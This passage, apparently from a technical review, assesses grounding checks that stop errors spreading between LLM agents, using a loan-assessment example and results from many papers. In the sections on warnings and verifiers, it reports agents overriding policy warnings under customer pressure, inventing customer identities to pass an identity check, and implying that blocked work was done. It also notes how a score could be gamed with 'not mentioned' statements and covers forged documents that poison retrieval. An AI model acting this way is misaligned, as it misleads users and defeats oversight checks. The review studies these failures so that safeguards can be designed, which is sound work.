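It stops the chain if the total is at least 0.55. No single signal can reach that threshold, because each contributes at most 0.4. Suppose the accounts plainly contradict the credit summary about Marlow, so it gets the maximum source score of 1, but it scores only 0.2 for drift and 0.1 for confidence. The weighted total is 0.50, so the summary goes through. A lender would do better to let a clear contradiction with the accounts stop the message by itself.

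### How well CHARM performed

Mishra planted errors in 1,500 runs of a GPT-4o agent answering questions that required facts from several documents. The methods included replacing the top search result with a false document, adding a misleading hint before the reasoning stage, and deleting words such as "possibly".

CHARM detected 89.4% of the planted errors. An error counted as detected if an alarm came no later than one stage after it, so the rule also counted alarms raised before the error, which could only have been false. CHARM flagged 5.3% of clean runs, but it isn't clear which runs that figure covers. Mishra gives the total as 500, while the four clean sets contain 200, 150, 150 and 100 runs, which add up to 600.

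In the runs with planted errors, CHARM produced 82.1% fewer wrong final answers than the same chain without detection. This reduction reflects repair as well as detection. CHARM detected 89.4% of the cases and successfully repaired 91.3% of those, or 81.6% overall, which is close to the measured reduction. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement among several answers to the same question, checked only the final output and reduced wrong answers by 18.5%. Mishra gives no repair rate for SelfCheckGPT, so some of CHARM's advantage may come from its repairs.

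Mishra also tested parts of the system on questions from HotpotQA:

| Version | Planted errors detected | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Source check only | 61.2% | 4.8% |
| Drift only | 54.7% | 5.1% |
| Confidence only | 38.3% | 3.9% |
| Source check and drift | 79.4% | 5.0% |
| All three signals | 86.1% | 5.2% |
| Full CHARM | 92.5% | 5.3% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Full CHARM adds only the rule that combines the three signals, yet detection rises by 6.4 percentage points. The rule might catch extra errors by adding up several weak signals, but Mishra doesn't explain how the version without it reached a decision. The single-signal versions can't have used the published rule either, because none of them could have reached 0.55.

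The table also gives little evidence of how well a source check catches misreadings. The planted errors on HotpotQA were false documents that replaced the top search result, so the source check compared outputs with partly false evidence. It might do better when an agent misreads correct documents. The errors on another dataset, MuSiQue, are closer to that case, because the documents were correct and the misleading hint came later. Full CHARM detected 86.1% of these errors, but Mishra didn't test the source check alone on MuSiQue.

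The best evidence on natural errors is a pilot with 50 HotpotQA runs that had gone wrong without interference. CHARM flagged 38 of them (76%), and Mishra judged that 34 of those looked like cascades. With only 50 runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 63% and 86%. In the 12 runs CHARM missed, the error first appeared in the final answer, which suggests the final answer needs its own check against the documents.

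### Sending the evidence along with the claim

A gate can check a later message against the documents only if each claim is still linked to the passage it came from. The simplest way to keep that link is to send claims in a structured record instead of ordinary prose. For Marlow's debt, the record might contain the claim, the name of the accounts, the page and line of the balance sheet, and the result of any earlier check.

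Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested how such records affect unsupported claims. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts and passed each through five small open models, which had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next. In one condition, each model received only the previous model's text. In the other, it received a record with the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history.

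| After five stages | Text only | With a record |
|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout: claims with unchanged meaning | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Same model throughout: share of details that lacked support | 31.1% | 2.1% |
| Five different models: claims with unchanged meaning | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Five different models: share of details that lacked support | 59.0% | 2.9% |

Some of the improvement may come from the format rather than the source information. A model may copy a claim when it has to return a "claim" field, but it tends to reword the claim when it has to write a summary. In the same-model chains, the gap was already large after the first model (98.1% versus 74.7%). Cao and Dou didn't test the parts of the record separately.

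The records also don't make an unsupported claim any truer or better supported, even when it arrives unchanged. The system neither checks claims nor blocks them, so the benefit depends on the decision agent noticing the word "unsupported" and acting on it. The experiment didn't measure whether it does.

Models can damage the records too. In the mixed chain, Mistral returned all the source information correctly only 64.6% of the time. The next model, Granite, scored 99.9%, but that score measures only how well it kept what it received. An operator could avoid this loss by having ordinary software store the source fields and reattach them at each handoff.

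*Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a related design in which a short handoff message keeps links to archived evidence. If something later goes wrong, the system can retrieve the evidence behind an earlier conclusion. Some evidence may not have been linked, so the system also searches the archive for records that share terms with the current task.

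### When the quotation is too short

A record can include a quotation from the source that doesn't support the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracking, warns that current systems often don't distinguish between quoting a source and supporting a claim.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often models quote a source accurately and how often the quotation supports the claim. Fourteen models answered 222 medical questions from official guidelines and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied an accurate quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but a model judge rated only 37.1% as fully supported by the quotations. For the best models, the share of fully supported claims was 72% to 78%.

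Most failures were partial. For example, a claim might contain three details and its quotation only two. When the team searched for better quotations in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so about three-quarters of the failed claims were in fact grounded. A gate that checks only the attached quotation would wrongly block these claims, so it should search the surrounding section before rejecting a claim.

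Structured handoffs also depend on the step that fills them in. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested handoffs that pair a quotation of each user requirement with a condition that a program can check. The program caught 78.7% of decisions that broke a requirement, compared with 59.0% for a model used as the checker. The remaining errors arose when a model first extracted the requirements.

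### Rejecting a claim when its source can't be fetched

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that grades AI agents' finished work against a list of criteria. It relies on a claim only after fetching the claim's source. A handoff gate could use the same procedure, although SAURON itself isn't one.

One part of SAURON, the investigator, searches the agent's files and the record of its actions. It submits each finding as an "evidence atom",

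a = (x, t, ℓ),

where x is the claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is the source's location. A separate verifier then works in three steps:

1. It fetches the content at location ℓ. If it can't, it rejects the claim.
2. If the claim states an exact fact, such as a stored value or the order of two events, a program checks it.
3. If the claim needs interpretation, a language model decides whether the source fully supports it. This model sees only the claim and the source, so the investigator's reasoning can't sway it.

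The verifier returns rejected claims with a reason, and the investigator can revise them. SAURON accepts a verdict on a criterion only if verified claims support it.

In the loan case, the retrieval agent would send "Marlow owed £4.2 million at the end of 2025" with the location of that figure in the accounts, and a program could confirm it. For the invented loan extension, the agent would have to leave the location blank, make one up or cite an irrelevant page. A blank or made-up location fails at step 1, and an irrelevant page should fail at step 3. The credit summary's claim that Marlow cut its debt by a quarter would need the locations of both years' figures. The verifier would fetch those figures from the accounts, not from the retrieval agent's report, and find that the debt had risen.

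The evidence type matters because different claims need different proof, and SAURON has twelve types. A claim that two records disagree needs citations to both. A claim that the agent never used a particular tool requires a check of every recorded tool call, since a search that finds nothing isn't enough. Likewise, if the retrieval agent reports that Marlow's accounts mention no lawsuits, a gate would have to check the whole document, because no single passage can support the claim.

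SAURON, using GPT-5.6 Sol as its model, scored an F1 of 0.96 on 2,586 human-labelled criteria, compared with 0.92 for the best rival. In a separate test with planted faults, it caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching clean cases. Two rivals that had the full record of the agent's actions caught 74% and 84% of the faults, with false alarms on 7% and 13% of the clean cases.

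Removing the claim verifier lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Removing access to the record of the agent's actions lowered F1 by 0.15. Access to the original evidence therefore mattered much more than checking each claim about it, at least when the investigator was a strong model. A weaker model might misreport its evidence more often and benefit more from the verifier.

Sanayei and colleagues took both sets of cases from one kind of agent, a personal assistant based on Claude Opus 4.8. The system is also slow for a gate, taking about 30 seconds and 21 cents to judge one criterion in the planted-fault test. An operator could reduce the time and cost by grouping related claims, as SAURON does, or by using the full procedure only for claims that decide the outcome.

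Keeping a source's location also lets a gate recheck a claim if the source changes. In one game in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, the best choice changed halfway through while the old notes stayed in memory. A grounded gate that re-scored its old notes switched to the new best choice after 2.5 rounds on average, compared with 7.8 for one that kept the old scores. The text-only gate did not detect the change within 20 rounds.

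### Checking claims against past cases

Some claims are predictions that no document can settle. *Post-Hoc Knowledge Grounding for Verifiable Multi-Agent Search and Rescue Decision Support* (Tan, Kurfess and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of seven agents that helps coordinators look for missing people. Its gate sits after the agent that combines the others' findings. The gate checks predictions of where a person is likely to be and what condition they are in.

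A language model turns each prediction into a record with six fields: the agent it came from, the type of claim, the type of person, the type of situation, the predicted value and the agent's confidence. The gate looks up how often that outcome occurred in about 12,000 past cases. It treats the claim as an anomaly if the outcome occurred in fewer than 15% of similar cases, or if the agent's confidence exceeds the historical rate by more than 40 percentage points. The gate accepts the claim, rejects it or leaves it for a person to review, depending on the rate and the size of the anomaly. It attaches its reasons, including the historical rate and any anomaly.

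In one example, an agent was 85% confident that a missing 72-year-old with dementia was in mountainous terrain. Only 8% of 1,247 past dementia cases had ended in such terrain, so the gate flagged the claim for review. Searchers found the patient on flat ground.

Tan and colleagues tested the gate on simulated agent outputs in 100 scenarios, repeated with five random seeds. The gate accepted 46.3% of claims, and 71.0% of those were correct, compared with 51.6% of all claims. Of the claims it rejected, 41% were correct. The reported figures don't always agree. The share of claims rejected is 9.9% in one table and 33.0% in another, which covers a larger set of scenarios. The stated threshold for acceptance is a historical rate of 70%, but the gate accepted a claim with a rate of 62% in the dementia case.

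The gate is more likely to accept claims that predict outcomes that were common in the past, so the claims it accepts should be right fairly often even if the agents add nothing. A useful comparison would be to always predict the most common outcome for each type of person, but the team reports no results for this.

The historical database is an outside signal, so this gate is grounded in the theorem's sense. But it tests whether a claim is typical, not whether evidence about this person supports it. A lender that compared reports with past applicants instead of the applicant's own accounts would likewise stop true reports about unusual companies and pass false ones about companies that look ordinary.

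## What happens to a flagged message

Microsoft's guide to its commercial checker, *Enforce Runtime Groundedness Detection*, lists three options for a flagged message: apply the checker's correction silently, send the message to a person, or block it if its score falls below a threshold. A gate can also delete the flagged claim, attach a warning, or have the retrieval agent search again.

Suppose the lender's gate has checked the three claims in the report on Marlow. It passed the £4.2 million debt figure and flagged the other two. The loan extension isn't in the accounts, and the claim that borrowings fell contradicts them.

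| Action | What the decision agent receives | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the report | Nothing, or a fixed notice | The agent decides without any debt figure, or waits for a report that never arrives |
| Delete the claims | Only the £4.2 million figure | The agent never learns that borrowings rose |
| Attach a warning | All three claims, two of them marked | The agent ignores the marks, or an agent in between drops them |
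| Rewrite | The £4.2 million figure and a statement that borrowings rose | The rewrite introduces a new error, or spoils a claim that the checker wrongly flagged |
| Search again | A new report, some time later | The missing document doesn't exist, or the search finds one about another company |
| Ask a person | The person's answer, later still | The person approves it without looking, or answers too late |

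These actions also have different costs, so under the cost rule each needs its own threshold.

### Matching the action to the error

A model can correct "borrowings fell" because the accounts contain the right answer. The accounts don't mention a loan extension, so the model can't correct a claim about one. The gate has to delete that claim, mark it as unsupported, look for more evidence or ask someone.

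*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a system designed to limit the spread of errors among agents by checking each claim against a record of confirmed claims. The system releases claims that follow from the record. It blocks claims that contradict the record and returns them for correction with the conflicting evidence. Anything else goes forward with an uncertainty tag, and the system records it as unverified so later agents don't treat it as established. If an uncertain claim comes from an agent that many others depend on, such as a summarizer, the system first searches for outside evidence and asks a model to judge it. If a false claim gets into the confirmed record, the system will block true claims that contradict it.

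This kind of sorting needs a checker that can distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones. Microsoft's product has two modes. The faster one reports only whether text is grounded. The slower one explains what is wrong with each flagged passage, but Microsoft recommends it for development and debugging, not live use.

Silent correction can also destroy evidence. In one of Microsoft's examples, the patient is called Kevin in the summary but Jane in the source, and the product changes the summary to match. That is right if the summary is about Jane. But if the retrieval agent had fetched Jane's record while working on Kevin's case, the correction would remove the best clue to the mistake. A decision agent that received both the original and the corrected text could at least detect the conflict.

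### Deleting, replacing and rewriting

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. A program split the answers into 7,926 claims. The language model Qwen-2.5-32B estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and 3,014 claims scored below 0.5.

The first method deleted all these claims. The second replaced each claim with the piece of source text that shared the most words with it. The third used a smaller model to rewrite each claim. Every replacement had to pass a second check by Qwen and contain no number, date or name that was missing from the source. If a rewrite failed, the system tried source text instead, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

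One answer stated that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while the other two methods kept the prison term and dropped the date.

Three model judges then looked for hallucinations in the repaired answers. Some of the figures below are calculated from others in the paper.

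| | Original | Delete | Replace with source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64% | 75% | 80% |
| Answers still flawed, according to Qwen | 94% | 54% | 62% | 65% |
| Answers still flawed, according to Llama | 91% | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| Answers still flawed, according to Gemma | 99% | 95% | 96% | 98% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion removed the most hallucinations and the most text, and rewriting removed the least of both. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Deletion cut the share of flawed answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen, 26 according to Llama and 4 according to Gemma. Qwen also chose which claims to repair, so its figure partly measures how consistent its own judgments are.

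The rewriting method also deleted more claims than it rewrote. Of the 3,014 flagged claims, 913 ended up with an accepted rewrite, 459 got source text, and the system deleted the remaining 1,642.

Text that counts as kept isn't always useful. In one restaurant description, the second method replaced an unsupported claim about the ambiance with a source sentence that called the menu scattered and overwhelming. This counted as keeping text, even though the replacement was about a different subject. The study did not measure whether the repaired answers were complete, fluent or helpful.

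Much of the damage came from claims that the checker flagged wrongly. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 claims to RAGTruth's human labels. Qwen flagged 2,584 of them, but the annotators had marked only 1,035 of the flagged claims as hallucinations, a precision of 40%. By those labels, deletion removed about three sound claims for every two hallucinated ones. Repairing only claims with a support probability below 0.1 would have left 451 more sound claims untouched but missed 83 more hallucinated ones.

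The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that the annotators had labelled clean. Deletion removed about a quarter of the text in this group, and rewriting removed a tenth. RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors, so some of these edits were probably justified, but nobody has checked how many.

Deleting an error can mislead a decision agent as much as the error itself, as with the figures that disappeared from Singh and Pawar's chain without a replacement. A gate could reduce this risk by leaving a note wherever it deletes something, such as "claim about the change in borrowings removed because the accounts contradict it".

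### How GSAR chooses between passing, rewriting and searching again

GSAR, Kamelhar's design for agents that investigate computer failures, uses one score to choose among three actions. A model judge first puts every claim in the report into one of four classes:

- grounded
- unsupported (Kamelhar calls this class "ungrounded", but it excludes contradicted claims)
- contradicted
- complementary, meaning a reasonable alternative view that doesn't conflict with the grounded claims

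In the loan case, a complementary claim might be that Marlow borrowed to buy machinery, an alternative to the explanation that it borrowed to cover losses.

Each claim also has a weight that depends on the type of evidence behind it. By default, the weight is 1.00 for a claim that comes directly from a tool's output, 0.95 for a specific figure, 0.85 for a complementary finding, 0.70 for a remark that the evidence doesn't mention something, and 0.60 for a model's inference. Kamelhar chose these weights by judgement and advises operators to adjust them using reports that people have graded.

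Let G, U, X and K be the total weights of the grounded, unsupported, contradicted and complementary claims. The score is

S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K),

where ρ is the contradiction penalty, normally 0.5. The score determines the action:

| Score | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | Proceed | The report goes forward unchanged |
| 0.65 to just under 0.80 | Regenerate | A model rewrites the summary from the existing evidence |
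| Below 0.65 | Replan | The system revises its plan and sends agents to gather evidence again |

The middle option, a rewrite, is meant to save money. It takes one model call, while a new investigation typically costs 10 to 100 times as much. The system also investigates again if the judge declines to give a verdict.

Suppose a report on Marlow contains three grounded figures with a weight of 1 each, an unsupported guess that the bank will extend the loan (0.6), and the contradicted claim that borrowings fell (1). The score is

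3 / (3 + 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.73,

so the report goes back for a rewrite. With ρ set to zero, the score would be 3 / 3.6 = 0.83, and the report would go straight to the decision agent. The penalty is what stops it.

However, a claim that the accounts disprove lowers the score less than a claim of the same weight that they don't mention, because the denominator counts a contradicted claim at half its weight and an unsupported claim in full. Setting ρ to 1 would only make the two penalties equal.

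True claims can also outweigh a false one. With ten grounded claims and one contradicted claim, each with a weight of 1, the score is 10 / 10.5 = 0.95. Even two grounded claims are enough. If a report states that Marlow owed £3.1 million at the end of 2024 and £4.2 million at the end of 2025, then claims that its borrowings fell, it scores 2 / 2.5 = 0.80. That just passes, although the claim contradicts the two figures. A lender that cares about the trend in borrowings would need a separate rule to stop any report with a contradicted claim about it.

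The recovery steps also have gaps. Kamelhar first describes the rewrite as keeping the same set of claims, which would leave little room for the score to rise, but a later example has the rewrite drop or soften the bad ones. The published procedure also limits only new investigations, to two by default. A report that keeps scoring between 0.65 and 0.80 would be rewritten forever, so a working version needs a limit on rewrites too.

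If the system runs out of investigations, it marks the report as "degraded" and passes it on with a banner. Kamelhar prefers passing on a report with a warning to dropping it silently. That makes sense when an engineer reads the report, but an automated repair system would need explicit instructions for handling the banner.

### Passing more reports is not the same as passing better ones

Kamelhar tested GSAR on claims from FEVER, a collection in which people have labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information. In the most realistic test, Kamelhar had a model turn each of 200 claims into a short report, with instructions to include a supported claim, a plausible but unsupported inference, and a confident statement that went beyond the evidence.

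| Judge | Proceed | Regenerate | Replan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 135 | 52 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 65 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 71 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 84 | 92 |

The number of passes varied more than fivefold across the four judges. Some of the difference may come from the reports, since the paper doesn't make clear whether all four judges received identical text. If the writing model followed its instructions, every report contained ungrounded claims, so GPT-5.4's 135 passes are mostly or entirely missed errors. The thresholds of 0.80 and 0.65 can't be reused from one judge to another.

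Another test scored single claims instead of reports. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, GSAR passed 100 of 200 claims, compared with 35 for a simpler rule that required some grounded support and no contradiction. Kamelhar presents this as a 185% improvement in the rate of grounded output. But of the claims labelled as lacking enough information, Opus had put 44% into the complementary class, which counts as support. Without that class, only 18 claims passed. Many of the extra passes were therefore claims that a grounding gate should have stopped, because the human annotators had found no evidence for them.

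The result also changed in a later run with 1,000 claims, where Opus put only 2.6% of such claims in the complementary class and GSAR passed 30% of all claims instead of 50%.

GSAR was also worse at recognising contradictions than two existing checkers. It labelled 24% of the refuted single claims as contradicted with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and 6% with Opus. HHEM caught all of the refuted claims. RAGAS, which uses a model judge to count the statements that the evidence supports, caught 63% with GPT-5.4.

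The comparison is somewhat unfair to GSAR. HHEM's training data included FEVER, and both other methods got credit for any low score, while GSAR had to choose the contradicted class specifically. GSAR would still have penalised a refuted claim that it labelled unsupported. But it usually failed to recognise contradictions, so it could not give them the separate handling they are meant to get.

To test whether higher scores meant better reports, Kamelhar had Opus grade 50 of the deliberately flawed reports that GPT-5.4 had judged. The correlation between GSAR's scores and the grades was about −0.25 with both grading prompts. For single claims, it was +0.53 with one prompt and +0.25 with the other. Higher scores therefore did not indicate better reports in this test. There isn't enough evidence to conclude that they indicated worse ones, because the margins of error just reached zero and nearly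 all the reports got low grades.

One explanation Kamelhar offers is that GPT-5.4 often classed statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded. These statements are true, and each one raised the score of a report that also contained an invented claim. A retrieval agent could raise its score in the same way by listing things that Marlow's accounts leave out.

The tests only simulated rewriting and new investigations, so they did not measure how well these recovery steps work. In the runs with 1,000 reports, rewriting, the middle option, replaced 283 to 455 new investigations, depending on the judge. This saves money only if the rewrites fix the reports.

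In the larger study, after a login problem cut off access to the judges, four runs switched to a simple set of fixed rules without any visible error. Kamelhar found this only by auditing the records. A gate in live use should raise an alarm when its judge is unavailable.

### Warning the agent or blocking it

A warning leaves the decision to the agent, so the warning has to reach the agent intact. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that ordinary summaries and memory notes often keep a claim but weaken or lose its "unverified" label.

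Even the structured records that Cao and Dou tested sometimes lost information. With the same model at all five stages, 84% to 94% of the outputs at each stage kept all the source information they had received. If losses were independent and permanent, about 60% of records would survive all five stages intact. Some of the losses would be in fields other than the support label, so the label itself should survive more often.

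The wording of the warning matters too. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a confidence score or a written note can omit which part of a result is fragile and what the next agent should do about it. Marking a report on Marlow "grounding 0.73" signals that the decision agent should be careful but doesn't identify the trend in borrowings as the problem.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared warnings with blocks. The agent, Qwen3-235B, handled requests to an airline, such as cancelling a booking. A program used 16 rules from the airline's policy to check each change against the customer's records before the change took effect. The program compared actions with a database rather than claims with documents, so it was not a grounding check.

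The agent attempted 50 tasks twice under each of four conditions. In one, the program only displayed the relevant records and rules when the agent looked up a booking. In the warning condition, it blocked any action that broke a rule and explained why, but allowed the action if the agent repeated it. In the last, it blocked such actions every time.

| Condition | Tasks completed correctly | Rule-breaking changes made |
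|---|---|---|
| No check | 39% | 26 |
| Records and rules displayed | 52% | 4 |
| Warning | 49% | 8 |
| Block | 54% | 0 |

The agent overrode 8 of 30 warnings, including 6 to cancel bookings that didn't qualify. It was usually under pressure from the simulated customer. In one case, the customer said a colleague had already promised the cancellation, and the agent went ahead as "a goodwill gesture". A warning attached to a report on Marlow would be weaker than these, because the decision agent could ignore it without having to repeat anything.

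All three kinds of check did better than no check, but the differences in success among them could be due to chance. Blocking was clearly better only at reducing the number of rule-breaking changes. The benefit also depended on the agent. Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model, tried to break the rules in 3.5% of its attempts, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B, and blocking barely changed the smaller model's success rate (73.0% without, 75.5% with).

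A blocking gate suits airline rules because a database can confirm whether a ticket is insured. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes judgement, and blocking did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it on judgements. In a benchmark called PM-Bench, an agent works through a simulated week and must notice from the text when each task is due. A gate that enforced another model call's judgement of which tasks were due cut the smaller agent's score from 0.63 to 0.55. It refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct. Displaying the list of tasks without enforcing it raised the score to 0.72.

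This suggests that a grounding gate should block a message only when a program can prove the error, such as a figure that doesn't match the accounts, and should use warnings or further checks when the verdict depends on interpretation. This conclusion is tentative because neither test involved reports and source documents.

A block can also go unnoticed. In the study's main test environment, agents carried out the steps of a procurement project, and a gate refused to record any step that was cancelled, already finished or not yet allowed. The smaller agent learned of a refusal only on the next turn, and after 70 of its 86 refused actions, the user was left with a message that implied the work was done. When the system added a notice of the refusal in the same turn, no such message remained in any of 89 cases, and the success rate stayed the same. If the lender's gate stops a report, it should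 notify both the retrieval agent and the decision agent immediately.

### What rejections cost

After an action is blocked, the agent still has to find an acceptable alternative. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this on simulated airline and retail tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. A verifier checked each proposed action before it took effect. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try again. After three rejections in a row, the system accepted the last proposal anyway.

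The success rate was 21.3% in runs with no problems and 18.7% in runs where the verifier rejected at least one action. It was 13.1% in runs where a tool returned an error, and 7.7% in runs with both tool errors and rejections. Sah and colleagues infer that the two compound each other.

Difficult tasks probably produce more rejections, more tool errors and more failures, so these comparisons don't show that rejections caused the failures. A better comparison is with the same models running without a verifier. With the results for both models and both kinds of task combined, agents completed about 17% of tasks whether or not they had a verifier. Rejections therefore had little or no effect on the overall completion rate.

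Runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly because the design also added a planning step.

The agents gained little safety in return. GLM-4-9B completed 0.7% of airline tasks without breaking a rule when it had no verifier, and about 5% when it had one. On retail tasks, the verifier stopped 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals, yet the share of tasks completed safely never exceeded 0.6%. The agent often invented customer details to get past an identity check, and a single invented identity that gets past the verifier makes the whole run unsafe. In one unchecked run, the agent entered "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, and the system accepted them.

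More attempts would not have helped much. Over 95% of rejections led to a new proposal that the verifier accepted. Only 28 runs reached three rejections in a row, and in those the verifier gave the same reason each time. The system then let the last proposal through, and just one of the 28 runs succeeded.

Retries can weaken a grounding gate, because a rewritten claim may be accepted without being correct. Suppose a retrieval agent keeps rewriting an unsupported claim without finding any evidence, and the checker misses 22% of ungrounded claims, as HalluGuard does on RAGTruth. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of three versions is 53% (1 − 0.78³). The gate should therefore limit the number of rewrites and require new evidence for an unsupported claim, so that better wording alone can't get it accepted. When the limit is reached, it is usually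 better for a lender to hold the loan for a person to review than to accept the last version automatically.

### Pausing to ask for what is missing

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose "informed abstention", in which the system pauses before an action, names what is missing and chooses a way to get it. They describe three kinds of gap:

| What is missing | Example | What the system does |
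|---|---|---|
| Information the action requires | A manager asks for a bonus for "Sarah" without saying which Sarah or how much | Asks for those details |
| Confirmation of a fact | A tool's reply doesn't show whether an earlier change worked | Runs one limited check, then hands over to a person if that fails |
| Permission | The next step would delete a database | States exactly what it will do and asks for approval |

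Nothing in the accounts shows that the bank has agreed to extend Marlow's loan. The gate could report this specific gap, rather than only that the check failed, and then have the retrieval agent search once for the bank's letter. If the search found nothing, a loan officer would receive the claim, a record of what the system had tried, and a specific question to ask the bank. This would take the officer much less work than reading the whole report to find out why a program rejected it.

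Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the idea with seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 of them, something was missing and the agent was supposed to pause, while the other 24 supplied everything it needed. A program checked each action before it ran, and a separate model judged whether the user had given permission.

Depending on the model, the system blocked 87.5% to 91% of the actions that should have waited and completed 75% to 92% of the authorised tasks. There were only 24 authorised tasks, of which the models completed 18 to 22, so the differences in completion rate between models mean little.

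Instructing the agents to be careful had unpredictable effects when used alone. With no safety instructions, GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model tested, stopped 53% of risky actions and completed 19 of the 24 authorised tasks. When instructed to pause if something was missing, it stopped 83% of risky actions but completed only one authorised task. With the checking program, it stopped 90% and completed 22. The instructions improved both results for GPT-5.4-mini and the two Gemini models.

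Only 24 of the 120 incomplete tasks involved a fact that the agent couldn't confirm, which is the case closest to an ungrounded claim. The test also scored each task when the agent acted or paused, so it did not measure how often the follow-up question, search or handover led to the right decision.

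## Errors that come from the documents themselves

Suppose someone who wants the lender to approve Marlow forges a letter from the bank, stating that it will extend Marlow's loan to 2030, and puts it in the folder. The lender's retrieval agent searches again and finds the letter. The claim that the gate flagged earlier now passes, even though the checker is working as designed, because the forged letter supports it.

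A working grounding check can pass five kinds of error that start in the documents:

| Problem with the document | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False | Marlow's accounts leave out the director's £2 million loan | The company's bank statements |
| Outdated | The agent finds the 2024 accounts and reports Marlow's debt as £3.1 million | The 2025 accounts |
| About another entity | The agent finds the accounts of Marlow Joinery Northern, a separate company that owes £400,000 | The company registration number |
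| Planted | The forged letter | A call to the bank |
| One side of a conflict | The accounts put the debt at £4.2 million and the bank's records put it at £4.9 million, but the report gives only the first figure | A comparison of the two documents |

The checker may pass the last error even if it has both documents, because support from the accounts alone is usually enough.

### One false document among many true ones

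*DRNOISE* (2026) measures how much damage a single false document can do. Its 100 research tasks can each be solved by combining business records. In one task, the agent has to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record names this supplier, but two separate chains of records lead to it. Each agent attempted the tasks both with and without an added false document, such as a trade review that named the wrong supplier.

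| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Tasks solved without it where the agent then gave the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

All the true records were still available. Agents that gave the false answer tended to search less and read fewer records, but some gave it even after retrieving evidence that disproved it. Instructions to verify claims reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

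The paper uses a simple model to show how a capable agent can fail in this way. Suppose it takes m more steps to disprove the false answer, and the agent stops before each step with probability s. The chance that it gives the false answer is then

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

If an agent needs five steps to find a disproof and has a 20% chance of stopping before each, it will miss the disproof 67% of the time, even if it always answers correctly after finding one. A larger search budget doesn't help, because the agent stops before using it.

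This test is hard because the false document states its answer outright, while the true answer has to be pieced together. An agent would probably do better at looking up Marlow's total debt, which is on one page of the accounts. Checking whether Marlow pays its suppliers on time is closer to the test, because the answer may be spread across dozens of invoices. A grounding check would also have trouble there, since one document directly supports the false answer and the contradiction appears only when several records are combined.

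Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar weakness in agents that write long reports. One misleading document raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average, not counting reports that only mentioned or rejected the conclusion. The document's position in the search results made almost no difference, and extra misleading documents added little. The source's apparent authority and the writing style mattered more.

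The agents' models could recognise these documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models, each with a search tool, all judged it misleading. Three of those five models also powered the research agents. A model that can spot a falsehood when told to check one document may still accept it during a long research task.

### When the check relies on the same documents

Zhu and colleagues also had a second agent check each finished report claim by claim. This reduced the number of false conclusions but didn't eliminate them. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, including the misleading document.

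*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how a support score can look better as answers get worse. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 37 questions about well-known facts using three retrieved passages, some of which a program had altered. Of the answers that were correct with clean passages, the model lost 0.4% when the program changed nothing, 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. Many of these losses were refusals to answer, which are safer for a lender than false figures. The altered detail appeared in 23.5% of answers with two altered passages and 15.2% with three.

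An earlier version of the study scored support by counting the words that an answer shared with its passages, including the altered ones. Unsupported answers fell from 28.9% to 12.2% by that measure as the corruption increased. Most of the fall came from refusals, which the measure counted as supported, but the unsupported share of the other answers also fell, from 33.1% to 25.4%. Fasolino has since withdrawn the claim that unsupported answers became rarer. An entailment model measures support much better than a word count, but it would also count a faithful copy of an altered passage as grounded.

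Telling models to use only the retrieved passages can remove another protection, because models that follow this instruction won't use their own knowledge to correct a false document. The same model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly from its training when it had no passages, compared with 77.6% when it had clean passages and was told to use nothing else. When the passages were true but irrelevant, it refused to answer every time.

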